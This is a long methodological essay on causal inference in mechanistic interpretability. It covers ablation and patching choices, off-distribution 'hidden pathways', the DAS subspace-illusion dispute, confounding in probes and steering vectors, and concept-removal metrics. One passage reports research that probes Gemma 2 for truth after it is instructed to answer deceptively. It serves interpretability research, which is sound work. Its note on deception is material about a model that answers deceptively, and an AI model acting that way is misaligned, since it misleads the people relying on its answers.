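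A narrower claim needs less support. For example, Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads with activations from prompts that had the two opening names in reverse order. For this experiment, they could write in the abstract: "In GPT-2 small, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 causally affect the model's logit difference between two names, partly by passing on where the repeated name first occurred." The identification strategy is activation patching between paired prompts. The estimand is the average change in logit difference over the study's prompts, which was −4.54. They could put the remaining three requirements in a table.

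| Assumption | Reason to believe it | What would count against it | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For these heads, the paired prompts differ only in the order of the names | Both prompts contain the same words | The effect vanishes when extra words keep the two mentions of the repeated name equally far apart | The heads may pass on the distance between the mentions |
| 2. Later layers treat the patched outputs as they treat ordinary ones | Each patched value comes from a real prompt | The patch makes later heads behave in ways they never do on real prompts | The patch has an effect, but the heads may work differently in ordinary runs |
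| 3. The logit difference captures the model's choice | Without a patch, the right name almost always beats the wrong one | After the patch, some third word often scores highest | The claim covers only the preference between the two names |
| 4. The study's prompts represent other sentences of this kind | The prompts vary the names, places and objects | The effect is much smaller in sentences from books or news | The claim holds only for the study's sentence patterns |

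The assumption about later layers is the least secure of these. Each patched output occurs on some real prompt, but the patched run combines it with activations from a different prompt, and there may be no real input that produces that combination.

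## Choosing an intervention and checking that it is valid

A patch can put the network into a state that no real prompt would produce. Conclusions about how the network normally works then depend on how it behaves in that unfamiliar state. Some types of intervention are more likely to cause this problem than others, and researchers can check for it.

Philosophers of causation have worked out what conditions an intervention must meet for its result to count as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses James Woodward's 2003 account as an alternative to Pearl's. It requires an intervention that tests $X$'s effect on $Y$ to change $X$, cut $X$ off from its usual causes, affect $Y$ only through $X$, and be unrelated to anything that affects $Y$ by another route. Suppose we test whether lowering blood pressure prevents strokes by using a pill that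 also thins the blood. The pill fails the third condition, because if patients who take it have fewer strokes, the thinner blood may be the reason.

Overwriting the output of head 9.9 meets all these requirements if $X$ is that output, because the patch can affect the logits only through $X$. It may not meet them if $X$ is "the information about who receives the gift". The head's output is a vector, and one taken from another prompt may also carry different information about the position of the names or anything else the head passes on. Any of these differences could change the logits.

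"Ablate the head" is also an ambiguous treatment, like obesity, because it doesn't specify what should replace the head's output. Suppose a head writes 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the other half. Zero ablation gives later layers a 0, far below anything they normally receive. Mean ablation gives them a 10, which is close to both values but never occurs. Using the head's output from a random prompt gives them a 9 or an 11, which the head does produce, but half the time it differs from the head's output on the current prompt. The consistency assumption, that a treatment has one version, holds only after the researcher has picked one of these replacements.

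The positivity problem in a network is that a patched run may not resemble any ordinary run. Researchers can apply any patch to any prompt, so they never lack data on a treatment. If the patched run is unlike ordinary runs, the experiment still measures the effect of that patch correctly, but researchers may learn little from it about what the network does on real prompts.

### What to put in place of an activation

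| Intervention | New value of the component | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Later layers treat zero as "no information" |
| Mean ablation | Its average over the task's prompts | Later layers treat the average as uninformative, even if no prompt produces it |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a randomly drawn prompt | A value from an unrelated prompt doesn't mislead later layers |
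| Optimal ablation | The constant that disturbs the network's predictions least | The constant doesn't do the component's job for it |
| Added noise | Its own value plus random numbers | The noise destroys the relevant information and nothing else |
| Swap between matched prompts | Its value on a prompt that differs in one respect | The prompts differ only in the property under study |
| Steering | Its own value plus a chosen vector | The vector changes one concept, by an amount the network could meet in practice |

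*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can harm performance: deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information. If a researcher replaces a Name Mover's output with its output on a sentence about Anna and Tom, the network loses its evidence for "Mary" and gains evidence for "Anna". Spoofed information can also contradict what other components pass on, which may put later layers into states that never occurred in training. Usually only deletion is relevant to whether a component matters, but an ablation measures the combined effect of both.

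Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt, so they remove all the information the component carried about that prompt. Added noise and matched swaps may leave some of it in place. Swaps are still popular because the two prompts share nearly all their words, which limits contradictions. Zhang and Nanda recommend them over added noise, which produced unusual attention patterns in their experiments. However, Li and Janson point out that someone has to design the matching prompt, and broad behaviours may not have a suitable one. The result of a swap also depends on which of the two runs receives the patch.

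Researchers usually use steering to change a model's behaviour over a whole passage of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) warns that perturbing a network can take it outside the range of its training and cause unusual behaviour. This risk grows with the amount of the steering vector that the researcher chooses to add.

### Optimal ablation

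To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace a component $\mathcal{A}$ with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\ \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact network's prediction on prompt $X$, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is its prediction with the component set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage over a mixture can't be lower than the damage from the best constant in it. Since $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt either, Li and Janson attribute any further damage from zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

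They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11 per cent as much as zero ablation. They reason that most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. The methods also ranked the components' importance differently. The correlation with the ranking from matched swaps was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

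However, the smallest estimate isn't always right. Suppose a head gives the same output on every IOI prompt and the network can't do the task without it. The best constant is then that output, so optimal ablation would wrongly give the head an importance of zero, as would mean ablation. Zero ablation would avoid this error. The constant $a^*$ also doesn't have to resemble anything the component produces on real prompts.

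Optimal ablation itself has more than one version. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts hasn't improved for 150 steps. They use the ordinary language-modelling loss, which compares predictions with the right next word, whereas Li and Janson compare them with the intact network's predictions. The difference matters for the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit of the right name, because removing one may improve the answers while still changing the network's behaviour. The choice of ablation also changes the scores of whole circuits.

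### How patching leaves the natural distribution

A patch can create an unnatural state even when every number in it comes from a real prompt. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, proves this with a simple case. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take one activation at the right edge, $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top edge, $c + (0, r)$. A patch that combines the first coordinate of the one with the second coordinate of the other gives

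$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat h - c\| = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

which lies outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues also prove that if patching can never leave a set of activations, the set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. They start from any activation in the set and replace its coordinates one at a time with values those coordinates take somewhere in the set. If no patch leaves the set, the resulting combination must also belong to it. A disc fails this condition, and the only convex shapes that meet it are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

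The theorem guarantees only that some patches leave the natural range. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, for example, about one random patch in ten lands outside it. The same proof also works when each coordinate is the whole output of an attention head. Swapping head outputs between prompts will then always stay within the natural range only if each head's outputs can occur with every combination of the other heads' outputs. That is unlikely for heads that all respond to the same sentence.

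Grant and colleagues also measured departures from natural activations for three methods in language models:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. They applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.
- *Sparse autoencoders* replace each activation with a reconstruction. They tested this on the same Llama model.
- *Boundless DAS* swaps a learned subspace between prompts. They repeated the earlier experiment on Alpaca.

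They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that points in one cloud would have to travel to form another. For all three methods, the distance between natural and altered activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural ones. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their published results wrong, because some departures from natural activations don't affect the network's computation.

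### Harmless and harmful departures

If the next step in a network multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, then adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to $h$ doesn't affect the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. The set of such vectors is the null space of $W$. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the remaining layers together and call a change harmless if it leaves the output of those layers the same.

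Departures along directions that the network does use can also be harmless. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of one number, which is usually near 1 when a second number is low and near 5 when the second is high. A swap could set the first number to 1 while the second is high. That combination never occurs naturally, but the first number is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

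Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out by the final answer doesn't affect a claim about that answer, but it may affect a claim about an intermediate layer where it hasn't yet cancelled.

Departures are most misleading when they activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after a patch. The patch may then produce the predicted behaviour by a route the network does not normally use.

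Their example is a small network that takes four numbers and feeds them to three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

This kind of unit, which outputs zero instead of a negative number, is called a ReLU. The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The class A average minus the class B average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

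| State | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

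The patch moves both B1 and B2 into class A, so a researcher who looked only at the output would count it as a complete success. But B1's whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. B2's score comes from $u_1$, which is also active on A1. This result still depends on the unnatural part of the state, because $u_1$ exceeds its threshold only with the 0.5 in the fourth position, where both class A activations have a zero.

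Grant and colleagues then project the patched states onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of A1 and A2. The network no longer assigns the projected states to class A, and Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural part caused the change. But both states project to the midpoint of A1 and A2, which scores zero. Every other weighted average of the two scores above zero, so the midpoint is the only one that the network doesn't assign to class A. The patch would therefore have failed this test whatever the reason for its success. A state can also lie inside the convex hull of a class without the network assigning it to that class, as the midpoint does. The activity of $u_3$ is better evidence of a hidden pathway, at least for B1.

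A patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. On natural inputs, the network chooses C only when the context number is above 1.25. After the patch on B1, it chooses C once the number is above 0.75. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this effect.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural activations

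Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods such as DAS, which learn what to swap. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the swap should produce. The average of these, $h_{CL}$, serves as a target for the patched activation $\hat h$, and training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\,\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

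which is lowest when the two are close together and point the same way. In the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering the IIA.

They tested a second version, which applies the penalty only to the swapped subspaces, using a small network that sorted artificial activations into ten classes. The activations had two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training the alignment on behaviour alone gave a divergence of 0.032, and training it on the penalty alone gave 0.007. IIA was above 99 per cent in both cases. In a harder test, they trained the alignment on one group of classes and applied it to another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new classes, and an increase of 0.1 in divergence was associated with a fall of about 3.4 percentage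 points in IIA.

This correlation may overstate the benefit of lower divergence, because the training objective may be a confounder. The 30 runs used three objectives, two of which included the penalty, and the choice of objective may have affected both divergence and transfer. The penalty also needs labelled natural examples for every combination of values. Its target is an average of natural activations, which can behave unlike any of them, as the midpoint of A1 and A2 does. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones, that their tests of the second version used only simple artificial data, and that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

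### The dispute over subspace patching

An earlier dispute concerned hidden pathways in the IOI task itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that DAS can find a direction that changes the output as predicted although the network doesn't use it. They explain how with a network that copies a number $x$ from input to output by way of three hidden units:

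$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every input. Only $h_3$ both varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in the value from $x = 5$ along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The activations for the two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along that direction, entirely because of $h_1$. Adding this difference raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 each. The state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5, the same output that patching $h_3$ would produce.

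Transformer MLPs have many dimensions where this can happen. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the position of the repeated name, first in this MLP's activations and then in the residual stream after the layer. They measured how much of the logit difference a patch removed and how often it flipped the answer. Removing more than 100 per cent of the difference means that the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

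| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without the part that Name Movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
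| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both tests. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction is part of the network's mechanism and that the MLP direction is an illusion.

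Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can include a disconnected part. Their example is $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as correct in the copying network. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching from input 5 into input 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If a direction is an illusion whenever its patch fails without the disconnected part, then even the correct direction would be one.

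The 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that scaling the output is 5. Wu and colleagues are therefore mistaken that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse. However, their broader objection to the test holds for this network. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's output. With rescaling, it also gives 5. Neither version of the test identifies $h_3$ as the better direction, because this network has only one output and all directions become the same once their disconnected parts are removed. The test is more informative in a real MLP, which has 768 outputs.

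Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They reproduced the low rate of flipped answers for the MLP direction (about 4 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the residual stream) and say that DAS failed to find anything in the MLP. They add that removing half of the logit difference can mean very little. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference without changing the answer. Their example is correct, but the logit difference in this experiment averaged about 3.5, so removing 46.7 per cent shifts it by roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component in a circuit where several contribute.

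Makelov and colleagues also found directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, a larger model, that could make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The objection to this experiment is stronger because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may fit only the rule "give the other prompt's answer". It would probably not work for other facts. In the IOI experiment, by contrast, the test prompts had new names, objects and sentence patterns.

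The two groups agree that patching the MLP direction affects the output, but disagree about whether this reveals anything about the network's own computation. The MLP might contain two signals about name position that normally cancel, and patching one of them would then expose something real. Makelov and colleagues think such near-perfect cancellation is probably uncommon. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This control is the best evidence in the dispute, because a layer with random weights can't have learned anything about names. It shows that a successful patch along a trained direction in an MLP doesn't establish on its own that the MLP carries the information. That conclusion also requires what Lin and Liu call pathway exclusivity, the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

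Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead. Everything that earlier layers pass to later layers at a given position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that position.

### Checks on an intervention

The simplest check is to apply several types of ablation to the same component. If a matched swap and zero, mean and resample ablation all impair the behaviour, the result doesn't depend on one version of the treatment. If only zero ablation impairs it, the component may supply a constant that later layers need, or zero may be too far from the component's usual output.

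A researcher can also measure how far patched activations are from natural ones, using the distances among natural activations as a baseline. Grant and colleagues suggest a procedure that also checks whether the departure matters:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the patched one, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Project the patched activation onto that surface. The departure is the difference between the patched activation and its projection.
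3. Add the departure to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, treat the departure as harmless.

In the network with three hidden units, the departure is $(0,0,0,-0.5)$ for B1 and $(0,0,0,0.5)$ for B2. Adding either one to A1 raises its score from 0.25 to 0.5, so the procedure flags both patches, including the one on B2, which activates no new unit. The procedure can still miss effects that occur only in contexts the researcher didn't include.

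For steering, adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vector shows how much of the effect comes simply from disturbing the network. If random vectors change the answer as often as the "honesty" vector does, the honesty vector's effect is no evidence that it represents honesty. Random vectors can be too weak a control, though, because many point in directions that later layers hardly use. The difference between the activations on two unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control. A direction found by training with DAS needs a control found by the same search, such as a direction DAS finds in the network with random MLP weights.

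The strength of an intervention matters too. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Researchers can test a range of strengths and mark which ones fall within the values that real prompts produce. An effect that appears only above that range is weak evidence about normal processing. In the three-unit network, gradually adding the patch vector moves B2 into class A immediately, whereas B1 stays in class B until more than two thirds of the vector has been added, the point at which $u_3$ becomes active. A sudden jump like this doesn't prove there is a hidden pathway, since networks also have ordinary thresholds, but researchers can look for newly active units at the strength where it occurs.

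Finally, researchers should test the intervention in varied contexts, including ones unlike those used to design it. For IOI, this means prompts with new names and sentence patterns, as well as ordinary text that doesn't involve giving. Makelov and colleagues examined their residual-stream direction on both IOI prompts and OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. No set of contexts can rule out every hidden effect, so researchers should state which contexts they tested when they make their claim.

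## Checking for confounding

Even a well-chosen intervention can leave doubt about which concept produced its effect. Social scientists face a similar problem when they study how a treatment works. *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) discusses an experiment that showed people randomly chosen news stories about immigrants. Some stories increased opposition to immigration, and the experimenters concluded that these stories did so by making people anxious. The conclusion that anxiety was a mediator depends on an assumption called sequential ignorability.

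### Sequential ignorability

In a simplified version of the experiment, $T$ is 1 for a negative story about immigration and 0 for an unrelated story. $M(t)$ is the anxiety a person would feel after story $t$, $Y(t,m)$ is the opinion they would hold after story $t$ with anxiety $m$, and $X$ is what the researchers recorded about them beforehand. Sequential ignorability requires, for all values of $t$, $t'$, $m$ and $x$,

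$$\{Y(t',m),\ M(t)\} \perp T \mid X = x, \qquad Y(t',m) \perp M(t) \mid T = t,\ X = x$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The first condition concerns people who are alike on $X$. Which story they see must be unrelated to the anxiety and opinions they would have under either story. The second concerns people who are alike on $X$ and saw the same story. How anxious they became must be unrelated to the opinion they would hold at any given level of anxiety. There is also a positivity requirement, that each kind of person could have seen either story and reached any level of anxiety.

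Random assignment of the stories guarantees the first condition but not the second, because nobody randomly assigned the anxiety. Fearful people may become more anxious after a threatening story and may also be more hostile to immigration regardless of how anxious they feel. The data can't rule this out. Ting and Linero (2023) found a likely case of this problem in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Mediation Effects with Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, when they studied smoking and medical costs. Smoking raised costs by worsening health, but it also seemed to lower them directly by nearly as much. They suspect that variables missing from their analysis produced this apparent direct reduction.

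Recording more variables helps only if the treatment doesn't affect them. The story might change people's beliefs about the cost of immigration, and those beliefs might affect both anxiety and opinion. Adjusting for these beliefs doesn't satisfy sequential ignorability, because $X$ can include only variables whose values were fixed before the treatment.

Even a second experiment that assigned the mediator at random would not be enough to identify the effect that passes through the mediator. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which, on average, the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2, but the effect through the mediator is −0.2. The effect is negative because the people whose mediator rises under treatment are people whose outcome falls when the mediator rises.

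### Why setting an activation removes the confounder

Suppose a researcher records head 9.9's output and the logit difference on many IOI prompts, without changing anything. The S-Inhibition heads influence head 9.9 and the other Name Movers too, so the head's output could correlate with the logit difference even if the other Name Movers did all the work. Let $A$ stand for the prompt and everything the network computes before the head:

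$$M = f(A), \qquad Y = g(M, A)$$

$A$ is a common cause of $M$ and $Y$. Patching replaces the first equation with a constant. This cuts every connection into the head but leaves $A$ unchanged. The difference between two runs on the same prompt, $g(m', A) - g(m, A)$, can therefore come only from the head. The researcher doesn't need to know what $A$ represents, because the program stores it and can reproduce it exactly.

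If $X$ contains the whole prompt, the second condition of sequential ignorability holds trivially, because the prompt fixes the head's output. But positivity fails for the same reason, since ordinary runs never show what a different output would do on that prompt. Patching supplies runs with a different output. It also avoids the −0.2 error, provided the researcher patches each prompt with the value from its own partner and averages the results. Multiplying one average effect by another could still give the wrong sign.

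This argument covers the effect of an activation on the output. Confounding is still possible when the claim is about a concept, or when the researcher has observed the network without intervening on it.

| Source | Causal graph | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The prompt determines two parts of the activation. The probe uses one and the output depends on the other | The probe is accurate, but changing what it reads doesn't change the output | Overwrite the part that the probe reads |
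| Prompt pair | A rewording changes the intended concept and a second feature, which affects the output | The effect varies with the wording | Vary the two independently, and patch between prompts that differ only in the second feature |
| Direction or SAE feature | One vector changes two concepts, and only one affects the output | A vector built from other prompts has a different effect | Rebuild the vector from balanced prompts and measure both concepts after the edit |
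| Coarse variable | Earlier activations determine both the variable and the rest of the state, and both affect the output | Two edits give the variable the same value but lead to different outputs | Keep the variable fixed and swap in the rest of the state from other prompts |
| Generated text | A word already written affects both a later activation and the final answer | The activation predicts the answer only after the telling word has appeared | Fix the text so far, then change the activation |

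### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A network stores two values for each request: $h_1$ is 1 if the request is harmful, and $h_2$ is 1 if it mentions a weapon. Each is 0 otherwise. The network refuses when $h_2$ is above 0.5 and does not use $h_1$.

| Request | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Number of prompts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mentions a weapon | (1, 1) | 450 | Refuses |
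| Harmless, no weapon | (0, 0) | 450 | Complies |
| Harmful, no weapon | (1, 0) | 50 | Complies |
| Harmless, mentions a weapon | (0, 1) | 50 | Refuses |

The two concepts, harmful requests and mentions of weapons, agree on 90 per cent of the prompts. A probe that outputs "yes" when $h_1 + 0.8h_2$ is above 0.9 identifies harmful requests with 100 per cent accuracy and mentions of weapons with 90 per cent accuracy. The network also refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and only 10 per cent of harmless ones, so it appears to detect harm.

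Setting $h_1$ to 0 on the harmful requests leaves the refusal rate at 90 per cent, while setting $h_2$ to 0 lowers it to zero. The network therefore relies on the mention of a weapon, even though the probe classifies harmfulness perfectly.

A less careful intervention would give the wrong answer. Subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a "harmfulness vector" of $(1, 0.8)$. Adding it to the activations on harmless requests raises their refusal rate from 10 to 100 per cent, entirely because of the 0.8 in the second position. If the researcher had used 250 prompts of each kind, the vector would have been $(1, 0)$, and adding it would not have changed the refusal rate.

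If the concepts agree on a share $a$ of the prompts and the disagreements are split evenly, the second number in the vector is $2a - 1$. Adding the vector once makes the network refuse a weapon-free request only if $a$ is above 75 per cent. Adding it at double strength lowers that threshold to 62.5 per cent, so stronger steering requires better-balanced prompts.

If the concepts agreed on every prompt, no number of prompts could separate them, as Joshi and colleagues note for sentiment and topic.

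### Information that the network doesn't use

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the full input to a deterministic model constrains its later activations, so a probe can't uncover information that isn't in the input. Barez and colleagues note that a probe may read information left over from earlier processing. It may also read something else that predicts its labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may mostly detect which word is present, since most words usually belong to one category.

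A probe can still find the right answer in a network's activations when the network gives a wrong one. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the right answer in 73.9 per cent of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can read from each layer with what the model uses there. They trained a 12-layer image model to count black shapes, then patched activations between images with different counts. The model answers from a special position called the CLS token. A probe could read the count there with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that position changed the answer only in the final layers. Patching a position that showed a shape could change the answer in the middle layers, where the probe read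 the count poorly from such positions, but had no effect in the final layers, where the probe read it well.

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still copying information from the shapes to the CLS token, so later layers overwrite an early patch to that token. This is plausible, but the patches did not transfer the count cleanly. In one test with three shapes, patching raised the answer from one to two but never to three. A linear probe can also miss information stored in a nonlinear form, so its low accuracy on the shapes doesn't show that the count was absent.

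Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a similar delay during training, using saved versions of six Pythia language models. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 of 143,000 in every model. Adding a vector along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the other five effects went the wrong way, all of them within the first 2,000 steps.

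A variable so easy to read this early may be nearly explicit in the prompt, in which case the probe reveals little about what the network has learned. The steering results are also weaker evidence than the count of 43 suggests. Xun tried only one simple kind of edit, and for the three largest models, no effect anywhere in the study clearly exceeded the measurement noise. A repeat on two models from another family gave results in the same direction, but Xun rates them as weak.

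A probe can also mix information that the network uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 of the top 200 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for 16 random features.

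The gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent when the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the rest. The random features are a weak control, because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt and removing an inactive feature does nothing. The probe-only features are a better comparison. Removing them shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did, so they were active but had less influence on the answer. Even the shared features don't amount to a representation of truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and the model's answers became no more accurate.

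### Balanced prompts

Running a model on a pair of prompts is like running a survey experiment that shows people different texts. Assigning the texts at random doesn't prevent confounding in such experiments, as Fong and Grimmer explain in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*. For example, an attack advert may also differ from a positive one in tone, in subject and in whether it tells people where to vote. Random assignment ensures that similar groups of people see each advert, but these other differences between the adverts remain. To attribute a difference in responses to the attack, the researcher must assume that the other differences don't affect the response or that they are unrelated to whether the advert attacks someone.

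Fong and Grimmer examined 51 political science articles with text-based treatments. In 66 per cent of the 29 survey experiments among them, another feature of the text could explain the effect, and 97 per cent used a single text for each condition. With one text per condition, even a clear effect may depend on the rest of the wording. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of each text, which also lets researchers measure other features afterwards and adjust for them.

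Prompts are easy to produce, so researchers can vary the likely confounders independently. For the claim that the S-Inhibition heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, the likely confounder is the distance between its two mentions. A balanced set would contain equal numbers of prompts for each combination of order and distance, in many sentence patterns. Researchers can then test the claim by patching between prompts that differ only in order. As a control, they can patch between prompts that differ only in distance, which should have no effect. If it does, the original result needs a correction.

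### Removing a concept completely and selectively

Researchers who can't balance their prompts sometimes try to remove or change one concept inside the network. The edit must fully change the network's representation of that concept without affecting its representations of others. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls these properties completeness and selectivity, and measures them in BERT.

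Canby and colleagues used the task of choosing between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". Each edit was meant to change the target concept, whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, without changing the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The two often match in ordinary text, so they trained separate "validation" probes on sentences selected to make the two independent, and used these probes to evaluate each edit.

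If $\hat P$ is a validation probe's prediction for the target after the edit and $P^*$ is the prediction that a perfect edit would produce, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*) \quad\text{for a change}, \qquad c = 1 - \tfrac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*) \quad\text{for a removal}$$

where $k$ is the number of values the concept can take and $\delta$ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For example, after a perfect removal the probe should give singular and plural 0.5 each. If it still gives singular 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Selectivity is 1 minus a scaled measure of how far the prediction for the other concept moved. The table gives results for four of the six methods in BERT's final layer, at the settings with the best balance between the two.

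| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Repeatedly trains linear probes and deletes the directions they use | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Deletes a small subspace chosen to defeat any linear probe | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the opposite side of INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Moves the activation in the direction that most changes a nonlinear probe's answer | 0.89 | 0.40 |

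The two removal methods left much of the concept readable, so if a network's behaviour survives the removal, the network may be using what remains. FGSM changed the target thoroughly but also disturbed the other noun's number, which might explain part of any change in behaviour. No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep did best in the last three layers, but FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods did better in the first nine.

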